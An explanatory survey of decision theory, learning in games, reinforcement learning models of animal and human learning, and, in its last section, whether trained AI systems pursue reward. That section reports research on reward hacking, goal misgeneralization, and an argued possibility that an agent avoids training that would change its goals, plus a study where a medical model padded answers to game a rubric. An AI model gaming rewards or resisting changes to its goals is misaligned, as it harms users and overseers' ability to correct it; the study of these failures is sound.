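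An agent that knows everything about its situation can run into a contradiction if the value of an option depends on which option the agent chooses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which option A pays ½. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would choose A, it would prefer B, and if it knew it would choose B, it would prefer A. So no deterministic agent can both correctly predict its choice in this problem and choose the option that looks best.

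Their theory judges an agent by how it treats hypotheses over a long series of decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- Its own estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and can go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

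Suppose the hypothesis "choose A and get ½" is always right. The agent can then reject it only finitely many times, and must eventually expect at least ½. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must also earn at least ½ on average, which it can do only by choosing A nearly every time. The same reasoning leads the agent to one-box if one-boxing reliably pays well whenever the agent does it. A program can meet these conditions by holding an auction in each round, in which hypotheses bid the reward they predict and can no longer bid high if the actual rewards fall short.

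The theory makes no use of the reward an unchosen option would have given, unlike theories that require low regret. In the example above, an agent that always chooses A earns ½ when B would have given 1, so its regret grows by ½ every round. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer who earns 10 could have earned 15, so it has a regret of 5 per round, while a two-boxer who earns 5 has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that agents can keep regret low if they can randomise in a way the environment can't predict. But they find it implausible that rationality requires this, since minimising regret can mean earning less.

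Their approach also allows cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, and learners that minimise regret end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two of their agents can settle on any pattern of play that gives each more than the 2 it can guarantee itself, including mutual cooperation. This holds even though each agent cares only about the current round, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

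### When the predictors are also learning

In a game between learners, each player's environment includes other players who are trying to predict it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They assumed that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the other players' actual strategies a probability above zero.

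This condition is hard to meet. Suppose player 1 considers a set of strategies for player 2. Player 2's best strategy depends on its beliefs about player 1 and may not be in the set. Player 1 could add it, but as Meulemans and colleagues explain, this changes player 1's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, which player 2 may not have considered. Player 2 then has to revise its set, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains each player's best response to its beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players use.

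It is easy to find a small set of strategies that contains a best response to any belief about which of its members a player faces. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen date, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But players limited to this set can't consider strategies outside it, and several theorems show that various kinds of broader sets can't have this property.

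*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a solution that includes every computable strategy. It uses a reflective oracle, which a program can query to find out whether its own probability of producing a given output is above some number. The oracle's answer is correct if the probability is above or below the number, and can be random if the two are equal.

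Randomizing the oracle's answers prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 0 than 1, then outputs whichever is less likely according to the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 0 half the time, so the two outputs are equally likely and either answer is allowed. The same 50/50 randomization solves Death in Damascus.

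Wyeth and colleagues proved that players using a form of Thompson sampling converge to near-best responses in any computable game, even if they don't know its rules. For any margin, however small, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of the best response tends to 1. The strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that approaches the right answer, but there is no general way to compute how close each one is. The result therefore shows that players can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but it doesn't provide a practical method. It also doesn't lead players to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, where the best response to any fixed strategy is to defect.

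### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues change what the agents believe. Their embedded agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so an agent's choice can be evidence about other agents that resemble it. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma above against a near-copy of itself and assigns probability q to the copy making the same choice. Its expected payoff is 3q if it cooperates and 2q + 5(1 − q) if it defects, so it cooperates if q is above 5/6.

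They argue that such beliefs follow from a preference for simple explanations. A short program can describe a world with two similar agents because it needs to describe the agent only once, so a prior that favours short programs favours such worlds. They proved that with this kind of prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They also solved the grain of truth problem for embedded agents, with a predictor that can consistently reason about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

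If these agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar other agents are to it. These beliefs can still be wrong. An agent that always cooperates never sees how the other agent responds to defection, so it can keep believing that the two are similar when they aren't. Further conditions are necessary for agents to converge to an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.

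### Is ratifiability a requirement of rationality?

Bell and colleagues' theorem describes what value learners do, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should do the same. Defenders of ratifiability distinguish a decision from the act it selects. If you decide to one-box, you should expect the opaque box to be full, so you would earn more by taking both boxes. The decision to one-box seems defective because making it gives you a reason to abandon it.

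Some philosophers have argued that evidential agents would reach the same verdict if they reflected enough. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey thought that a predictor could foresee your act only through your beliefs and desires. Once you have examined these, your act gives you no further evidence about the box, so you have no reason to leave the $1,000. In the same way, an agent that knows its own p gets no further evidence from the action it draws.

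Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. The agent shifts towards whichever act currently looks better, and its act becomes weaker evidence as it becomes surer of what it will do. An agent that starts undecided moves towards one-boxing, because the act is still strong evidence. It stops when it is nearly certain to one-box, at the point where one-boxing raises the probability of the million by only 0.001, which is worth exactly $1,000. Huttegger shows that other plausible models of deliberation lead to two-boxing, and concludes that the theories conflict only when agents expect to carry out their choices imperfectly.

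Some problems also have no ratifiable option. In Death in Damascus, for example, neither city is ratifiable if you can't randomise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that the ratifiable version of causal decision theory works badly in such cases.

They judge a policy by whether the agent would have wanted to commit to it in advance, and show that a causal agent can often meet this standard if it changes its beliefs about where it is. Perhaps the predictor works by simulating you, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you think the chance is one half, one-boxing is worth

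½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing, because a simulated choice causes the predictor to fill the real box.

In Bell and colleagues' version, this idea restores what the policy gradient left out. Filling the box with probability p is the same as simulating the agent once and filling the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The real agent loses 5 by one-boxing and gains 10 when the simulated agent one-boxes, so the true slope is 5.

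Cooper and colleagues extend the method to predictors that don't simulate the agent. If the predictor's response varies smoothly with the policy, the policies a causal agent can accept always include the best one to commit to in advance, though they may include others. The method can fail if the response changes abruptly. It also requires people to believe that they might be a prediction in someone else's mind, which many causal theorists would reject.

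Poor results, such as −24 instead of 0.5, do not decisively refute ratifiable policies. A causal theorist can reply that the predictor rewards people who are disposed to choose badly, and that an agent facing a full box gains nothing by leaving the extra money. But the same theorist would pay for a contract that binds them to one-box if they could sign it before the prediction. A designer who writes a program before the predictor inspects it is in the same position, because the choice of program causes the prediction. Even by causal standards, then, the designer should write a program that one-boxes.

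This argument depends on when the predictor gets its information. If a predictor relied only on a person's DNA at birth, nothing the person did later could affect the prediction, and a causal theorist would see no reason to sign a contract at any age.

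## Comparing the model with animals and people

Reinforcement learning grew partly out of theories of animal learning, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since used its algorithms as hypotheses about brains. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, argues that animals' behaviour may be close to optimal for some set of problems, because evolution has shaped it through its effect on survival and reproduction. This gives a reason to expect the algorithms to fit.

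### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Suppose a rat sees a light before every delivery of food, until it expects food whenever the light comes on. An experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and food still follows. When the rat later hears the sound alone, it shows no sign of expecting food, although the sound has come before food many times. Psychologists call this blocking. It is hard to explain if animals simply learn which events occur together.

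In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when something surprises them. Each stimulus i has an associative strength Vᵢ, which changes after every trial:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + η(λ − ΣVⱼ)

Here η is a learning rate, λ is the highest strength the food can support, and the sum covers all the stimuli present. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal predicted. If λ is 1, the light's strength rises to 1 in the first stage. When the sound is added, the two strengths already sum to 1, so the error is 0 and the sound gains no strength. If the experimenter had presented both together from the start, each would have ended at ½.

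The rule also predicted an effect that nobody had seen. Suppose the rat learns about the light and the sound separately, so that each has a strength of 1, and then gets both at once, followed by the usual amount of food. It now expects 2 and receives 1, so both strengths should fall, even though food has followed every time. Niv reports that experiments confirmed this.

However, the rule can't explain why a bell that predicts the light also becomes attractive, even though no food directly follows the bell. It also treats a whole trial as one event, so it ignores the order and timing of what happens within the trial. The temporal-difference update solves both problems by comparing predictions from one moment to the next and treating a rise in predicted reward like a reward.

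### Dopamine neurons and prediction errors

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that some brain cells signal this temporal-difference error. They drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the errors r + V(s′) − V(s) are as follows:

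| Situation | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | Firing of most dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst after the juice |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Burst after the light, none after the juice |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Burst after the light, then a dip when the juice was due |

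The light still produces an error after learning because the monkey can't predict when it will come on. The dip came more than a second after the light, with nothing happening in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept some record of when to expect the juice. Hollerman and Schultz (1998) later found that the response to juice depended on how predictable the juice was at each stage of learning.

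The model needs a separate signal for every moment since the light came on, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain might produce these signals. Dopamine also does more than the model requires. According to the entry on reinforcement learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal remains strong, but dopamine signals also carry other information and vary more between brain pathways than researchers once thought.

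### A rival account of dopamine

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice given ten times as many trials in an hour did not learn more in that hour. In most temporal-difference models, they should have. The thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 seconds for another.

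| | 60 seconds apart | 600 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before mice licked in response to the tone | 94 | 8.8 |
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |

Both groups needed about the same total time to learn, so nine out of ten trials in the first group did not speed up learning. Mice with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds also differed tenfold, needing 176 and about 17 trials. Mice learning to fear a shock showed the same proportional effect.

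A modeller could reproduce these results by making the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but temporal-difference learning gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective account, in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for its cause. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) describes the animal as comparing the strength of its memory of a cue when a reward arrives with the average strength of that memory. A large difference suggests that the cue matters.

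The two accounts differ on what happens when an animal gets extra rewards that its original cue did not signal. Qian and others found that these rewards weakened the original association more when they came without a cue than when a second cue signalled them. They took this as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues in reply that animals may treat the two cues as alike, in which case every signalled reward still follows a familiar kind of cue. The dispute is unresolved. The mouse results are stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against the pattern of firing in the monkeys, which both accounts try to explain.

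### Habit and planning in the two-step task

Psychologists often identify habits with model-free learning and deliberate planning with model-based learning. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to separate the two. A player first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. Each screen offers two more options, whose chances of paying money change slowly.

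Suppose symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and symbol B has the opposite probabilities. A player chooses A, lands on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because a win followed it, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B because B leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the model-based learner's estimate of the blue screen's value by 0.1, it raises the value of B by 0.07 and the value of A by only 0.03.

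Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds, and as a group they made both model-free and model-based choices. In the mixture that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine signals, reflected both kinds of value. They had expected it to follow model-free errors alone. The activity was also more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. These results make it less likely that the brain has a separate model-free learner.

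Later results vary widely. In 2025, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reported an average model-based weight of 0.63. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, also from 2025, found no evidence of model-based planning in patients with brain damage or in healthy people. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave players more detailed instructions, and the players then made mainly model-based choices.

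*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that players often misunderstand the task, and that someone who plans with a wrong model can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. Conversely, some model-free strategies produce choices that look planned. The task therefore measures both how people learn and how well they understand the task, and a weight of 61% may not describe any lasting feature of a person's mind.

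### Working memory and habit

Much of what looks like learning from reward may not involve learning values. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets with 594 people. In the main task, people saw pictures one at a time and learned which of three keys was correct for each. They had two to six pictures to learn at once, and six are usually too many for working memory, which holds a few facts in mind for a short time.

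The mistakes were more informative than the correct answers. For each picture, two of the three keys are wrong. Someone who learns the value of each key should lower it after each failure, and so avoid the wrong key that has failed more often. People did avoid it when they had few pictures to learn. In four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks, earlier failures had no detectable effect in those blocks on which wrong key people chose. In two datasets, people late in the larger blocks tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

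The best model combined two processes. Working memory stores the latest result immediately but soon forgets it. A habit strengthens the link H between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, whether or not it was correct:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

A habit of this kind can't learn the right answer by itself. But working memory makes the person press the right key more often than the others, which strengthens the habit of pressing it. When Collins simulated a choice between two options, the habit by itself performed at chance, but it came to resemble a learned value when working memory had half the weight in each choice.

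Collins found the same result in a version with unreliable feedback, though with only 34 people. A model that added value learning as a third process fitted less well but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so some value learning may still take place.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, reached a similar conclusion from 617,871 choices by 862 people. Each person chose repeatedly between four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. These are the results for people whose choices had not been used to fit the models:

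| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Best standard reinforcement learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but any update rule allowed | 60.8% |
| Update can also depend on the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate, richer memory of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

The standard model compresses everything a person has learned about an option into a single value, but people seem to remember more than that. The weakness is not in the formula for updating that value, because allowing any update rule hardly improved the model.

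Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, automated the search for better models by having a language model write and revise short programs that predict the choices of people, rats, flies and monkeys. The best-fitting programs beat the best handcrafted model on all five datasets. In a four-option task with people, the programs replaced the value of the chosen option with its latest reward and moved the values of the other options towards the recent average. This implies that a high reward makes people more likely to repeat the choice they have just made, but that high rewards from earlier choices make them more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data, whereas standard models predict that earlier rewards would also encourage repetition.

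Replacing the old value with the latest reward is the same as using a learning rate of 1, which is sensible if payoffs keep changing. Infinitely many algorithms could fit the same choices, so you can't tell from a good fit which one the brain uses. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) raised this problem in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, and it also applies to the new models. When they gave the same people three similar tasks, a person's learning rate in one did not predict it in the others.

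### Matching and melioration

In 1961 Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys that each delivered food at irregular intervals. If a key supplied 70% of the food, it received about 70% of the pecks. This pattern, called matching, is close to the best a pigeon can do with such keys, because a key that it has ignored for a while probably has food ready. In 1979 Herrnstein and Gene Heyman made one key deliver food after an irregular number of pecks instead, and the pigeons still roughly matched, even though matching now got them less food than another strategy would have.

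Herrnstein's explanation was melioration, the tendency to shift towards whichever option currently yields more reward per choice, without considering how the shift will change the rewards. Suppose option A yields 7 − 5x and option B yields 5 − 5x, where x is the share of recent choices given to A. The average reward per choice is then 5 − 3x.

| Share given to A | A pays | B pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
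| 0 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A always pays 2 more than B, so choosers pick A more and more often until they choose nothing else and earn 2. They could have earned 5 by always choosing B. Always choosing A is also the only ratifiable policy.

If x covers the last ten choices, each choice of A earns an extra 2 now but lowers each of the next ten payments by 0.5, a total loss of 5. A learner can discover this if its state includes its last ten choices, because the task is then an ordinary MDP. Without that record, it sees only that A pays more immediately.

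People who play computer games with payoffs like these often drift towards the worse option. In 2009 Todd Gureckis and Bradley Love found that people did better when the screen gave them a cue to the game's current state, so their difficulty was at least partly in how they represented the situation.

### What a departure from the model shows

Someone who settles on A may have made a mistake, or may find it too much trouble to keep track of ten choices. But if their γ is below about 0.82, A is the right choice, because the extra 2 now is worth more than the ten later losses. Niv makes a similar point about animals, which may depart from a normative model because their brains are limited or because they are optimising something else.

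Experiments can help separate these explanations. Explaining the payoffs should correct a mistake, and multiplying them all by 100 should make it worthwhile to keep track. Neither should change the behaviour of someone who cares little about later rewards. In the two-step task, better instructions changed people's choices, which suggests misunderstanding. Effort may matter there too, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original version gave players little incentive to plan.

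Researchers can also measure the cost of thinking directly, by how much money people will give up to avoid a harder mental task. Haas describes experiments in which people valued a larger payment less if they had to do a harder task to get it.

Goals are harder to measure. Experimenters usually assume that people want points, but Haas notes that people may set their own goals, such as going to graduate school, and find progress towards them rewarding. Similarly, hyperbolic discounting could be an inconsistency or a reasonable response to doubt about whether a reward will arrive.

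A modeller who may choose any penalties and goals can make almost any behaviour look rational, as with the use of regret to explain the Allais paradox. A claim that pigeons or people are rational after all therefore needs independent evidence, such as a measurement of how strongly they avoid effort. People can also be shown the table of payoffs and asked about their choice. If they wish they had chosen B, they were probably making a mistake by their own standards.

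### State spaces and what people value

The cost of thinking affects which state space, or division of the world into states and actions, a person should use. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives a formula for the value of a representation c:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best policy someone can make using c, U is its value, and C is the cost of using the representation. If a record of past choices raises someone's earnings from 2 to 5 per choice, it is worth keeping if it costs less than 3 per choice.

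If a robot's only goal is to escape from mazes, its designer could use this formula to derive its state space from the reward, the mazes and the amount of computation required. The state space would reflect the robot's goal without adding anything to it. Aronowitz argues that people's state spaces, by contrast, are part of how they value things.

In one example, Masha grew up following Jewish religious law but is now an atheist who sees no reason to separate meat from dairy. When she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. Her current rewards can't explain why she divides her options this way, because the division comes from values she has given up.

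The way people divide situations into states also has other sources, including language. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction. French tends to use a new verb for such a change, while German often does not. Revising every division whenever a value changed would also take a lot of time, so a person with limited time may reasonably keep old ones. Aronowitz concludes that these divisions are part of a person's values, because they contain information about what matters to the person that is missing from their current rewards.

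This changes what counts as a mistake. Hamza always chooses the option he thinks is best for birds. But when he buys windows, he compares only single and double panes, even though he knows a visible coating matters more to birds. On the usual view, he values birds fully but thinks about the decision badly. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent about birds, and could become consistent either by thinking differently or by caring less. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but has picked up his brother's habit of categorizing things as a bird lover would. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, but is unsure whether readers will agree.

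There is good evidence that state spaces don't come only from current rewards, but the step from there to values is weaker. French speakers can notice a change of direction without valuing it, so Aronowitz needs a way to tell which divisions express a concern. Masha is a better case because her categories came from a value, though Aronowitz knows of no experiment that looks for past values in people's current state spaces. If Masha dropped the habit without regret as soon as someone pointed it out, it would seem to be only a trace of her old values. Aronowitz's description would fit her better if she wanted to keep it.

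## Checking what a trained system pursues

The designer of a reinforcement learner wrote the reward and can look it up, whereas a psychologist has to infer what a person finds rewarding. But knowing the reward does not settle what the trained system will pursue. By construction, training selects policies by reward, because each update tends to make the policy act in ways that led to more reward. Finding out whether the trained system aims at reward, and would keep seeking it in unfamiliar situations, requires evidence about the system itself.

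The two roles of reward also conflict in models of people, according to de Font Reaulx. Because reward drives learning, it has to be simple enough to come from innate signals, but it is also supposed to be what a person is trying to achieve. A sweet taste, for example, could drive learning, but few people would say it is what they are trying to achieve in life.

### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents will usually not have reward as their main goal. The argument concerns policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which use the return only to scale an update after the episode. The network need not observe or represent the return.

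Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each reward triggers an update that strengthens whatever computations led the robot to recognise trash and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. No update has strengthened a decision to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it. The robot may even avoid the button, because it can predict that pressing it would change its goals and leave the trash on the floor.

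Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Training does not have to produce such agents just because it selects for high reward, although people commonly argue that it must. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly care about other things, such as food and love. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

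The convergence theorems don't settle whether a trained system pursues reward, because they require the learner to try every action. That would include taking addictive drugs, which a real learner can avoid. AIXI does maximise reward, but only because Hutter defined it that way. Turner admits that people are a partial counterexample. Most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza, without the pizza, over a pizza that gave them no pleasure.

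Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that a system that understands the world well will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favour reward-seeking. Lukas Finnveden added that reward and task rarely match exactly. If people score the answers, a system can almost always score slightly higher by working out what will impress them.

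Steve Byrnes preferred to weaken Turner's claim and say only that agents won't necessarily try to maximise reward. An agent whose early rewards coincide with completing the task may come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. If it first comes to want to complete the task and then understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Richard Ngo agreed that an agent can acquire other goals before training converges, but thought Turner had overestimated how many researchers were confused about this.

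A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a policy aims at reward with probability p and otherwise aims at the task, and aiming at reward yields 0.01 more reward per episode. If p is set by the same kind of parameter as in the choice between repairing and never repairing, the average update towards reward-seeking is the learning rate multiplied by 0.01 × p(1 − p). Before multiplying by the learning rate, this is 0.0025 if p is ½, about 0.00001 if p is one in a thousand, and zero if reward and task always coincide. Christiano and Finnveden expect the difference in reward to be above zero, while Turner expects p to start near zero. Turner did not analyse language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so for them p may start higher.

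### Policies that learned another goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations that a correct reward can produce a policy with the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation means an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation to train agents on video games with randomly generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels.

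| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with two objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
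| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with two chests per key | Two keys per chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The CoinRun agent still avoided monsters and obstacles, so it had kept its skills after the change. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior, because it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably.

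The parts of a single agent can learn different goals. The agent's critic, the network that estimates values, gave high values to the wall at the end of a level, and adding or removing the coin made no clear difference. But the policy had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic valued the spot in front of the wall most.

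*CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that did generalise to the coin. Its agent kept learning on the altered levels without reward. The method therefore needs access to the new situations, but not someone to score them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that bears more directly on whether trained systems seek reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and it trained alongside an expert that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed the partner, kept incurring penalties, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe its past rewards, so a reward-seeker would have had the information it needed to stop following.

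The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of asking for the values of two unknown letters and then working out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?"

The agents in the games were small networks, and most of the examples came from researchers who were trying to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples give little evidence of how often the failure happens in practice. They also count a system as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if nothing inside it represents that task.

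### How language models learn from reward

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward usually arrives when the response is complete. It can come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or from a second model that scores the response. Because the transitions involve no chance, we can also treat the whole response as a single action.

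Many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The policy π should then maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. To find the best policy, define

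π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When we put this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β).

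Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the best policy gives the rewarded answer with probability 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45. A policy that maximised reward alone would give it every time. If β were 0.1, the best policy would give it with probability above 0.999.

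This model would be following the best policy for the objective its designer wrote when it chose the unrewarded answer 55% of the time. An assessor who saw those choices might wrongly conclude that training had failed or that the model had another goal.

### Axioms for penalised objectives

The penalised objective violates the independence axiom. With β at 0.5, always giving the unrewarded answer scores about −0.05, and always giving the rewarded one scores 1 − 0.5 × ln 10, or about −0.15. The best policy mixes the two and scores 0.25, whereas under expected utility a mixture can never score higher than its best option.

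Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proposes a way round this for a closely related objective, which adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The proposal distinguishes chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which belongs to the agent. Independence applies only to chance, that is, to lotteries over plans that contain no random choices by the agent. Other axioms then govern how the agent chooses:

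- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, not on which other actions are available.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if someone removed that action.
- Better actions get higher probabilities, and improving an action never makes the agent's situation worse.

The first condition nearly determines the policy by itself. Let ψ(d) be the ratio for two actions whose values differ by d. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the product of the other two ratios, so

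ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂)

Since better actions get higher probabilities, ψ must be an increasing exponential function, which gives the softmax rule with β as its temperature. The second condition then fixes the size of the bonus, and the value of a state becomes

V(s) = β log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/β)

Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose. An agent that makes its own random choice can still change its mind, which it could not do if it faced an identical lottery. On this account, the designer decides whether the agent should value this ability.

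The result extends to the worked example if we count β log π₀(y) as part of each answer's value. The two answers then have values of −0.05 and −0.15, and softmax gives the same probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. But this treats being likely under the reference model as good in itself, while most designers use it only as a safeguard.

The first condition is also doubtful when actions resemble each other. If a softmax agent has two equally good answers, it gives each with probability ½. Adding a reworded copy of one gives each of the three a probability of ⅓, so the repeated answer's total rises from ½ to ⅔. Pitis accepts that the axiom fails in such cases. A reference model avoids the problem if it divides an answer's original probability among its wordings.

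### What current models do

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training that raised a score but made answers worse. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, learned to answer medical questions using rubrics, which are checklists of things a good answer should contain. Another model checked each item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. Coverage of the checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate criteria, written by doctors to judge whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

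The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that question. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in long text. In another reply, the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, a change about as large as that from a harmless paraphrase. Because the reward is a weighted sum, easy items can make up for a missed decision.

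Shortening the answers by 42% did not help. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model restored answer quality only when it also stopped the model from learning, because such a penalty limits good and bad changes alike. Grouping the same items, and counting a group only if the model met every item in it, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version that also listed ways to fail each group raised the doctors' score to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0.

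This is strong evidence that the reward was badly stated, although a model, rather than doctors, applied the doctors' criteria. It isn't evidence that the trained model wanted points, because updates that favour long lists would produce the same answers in a model with no concept of a score.

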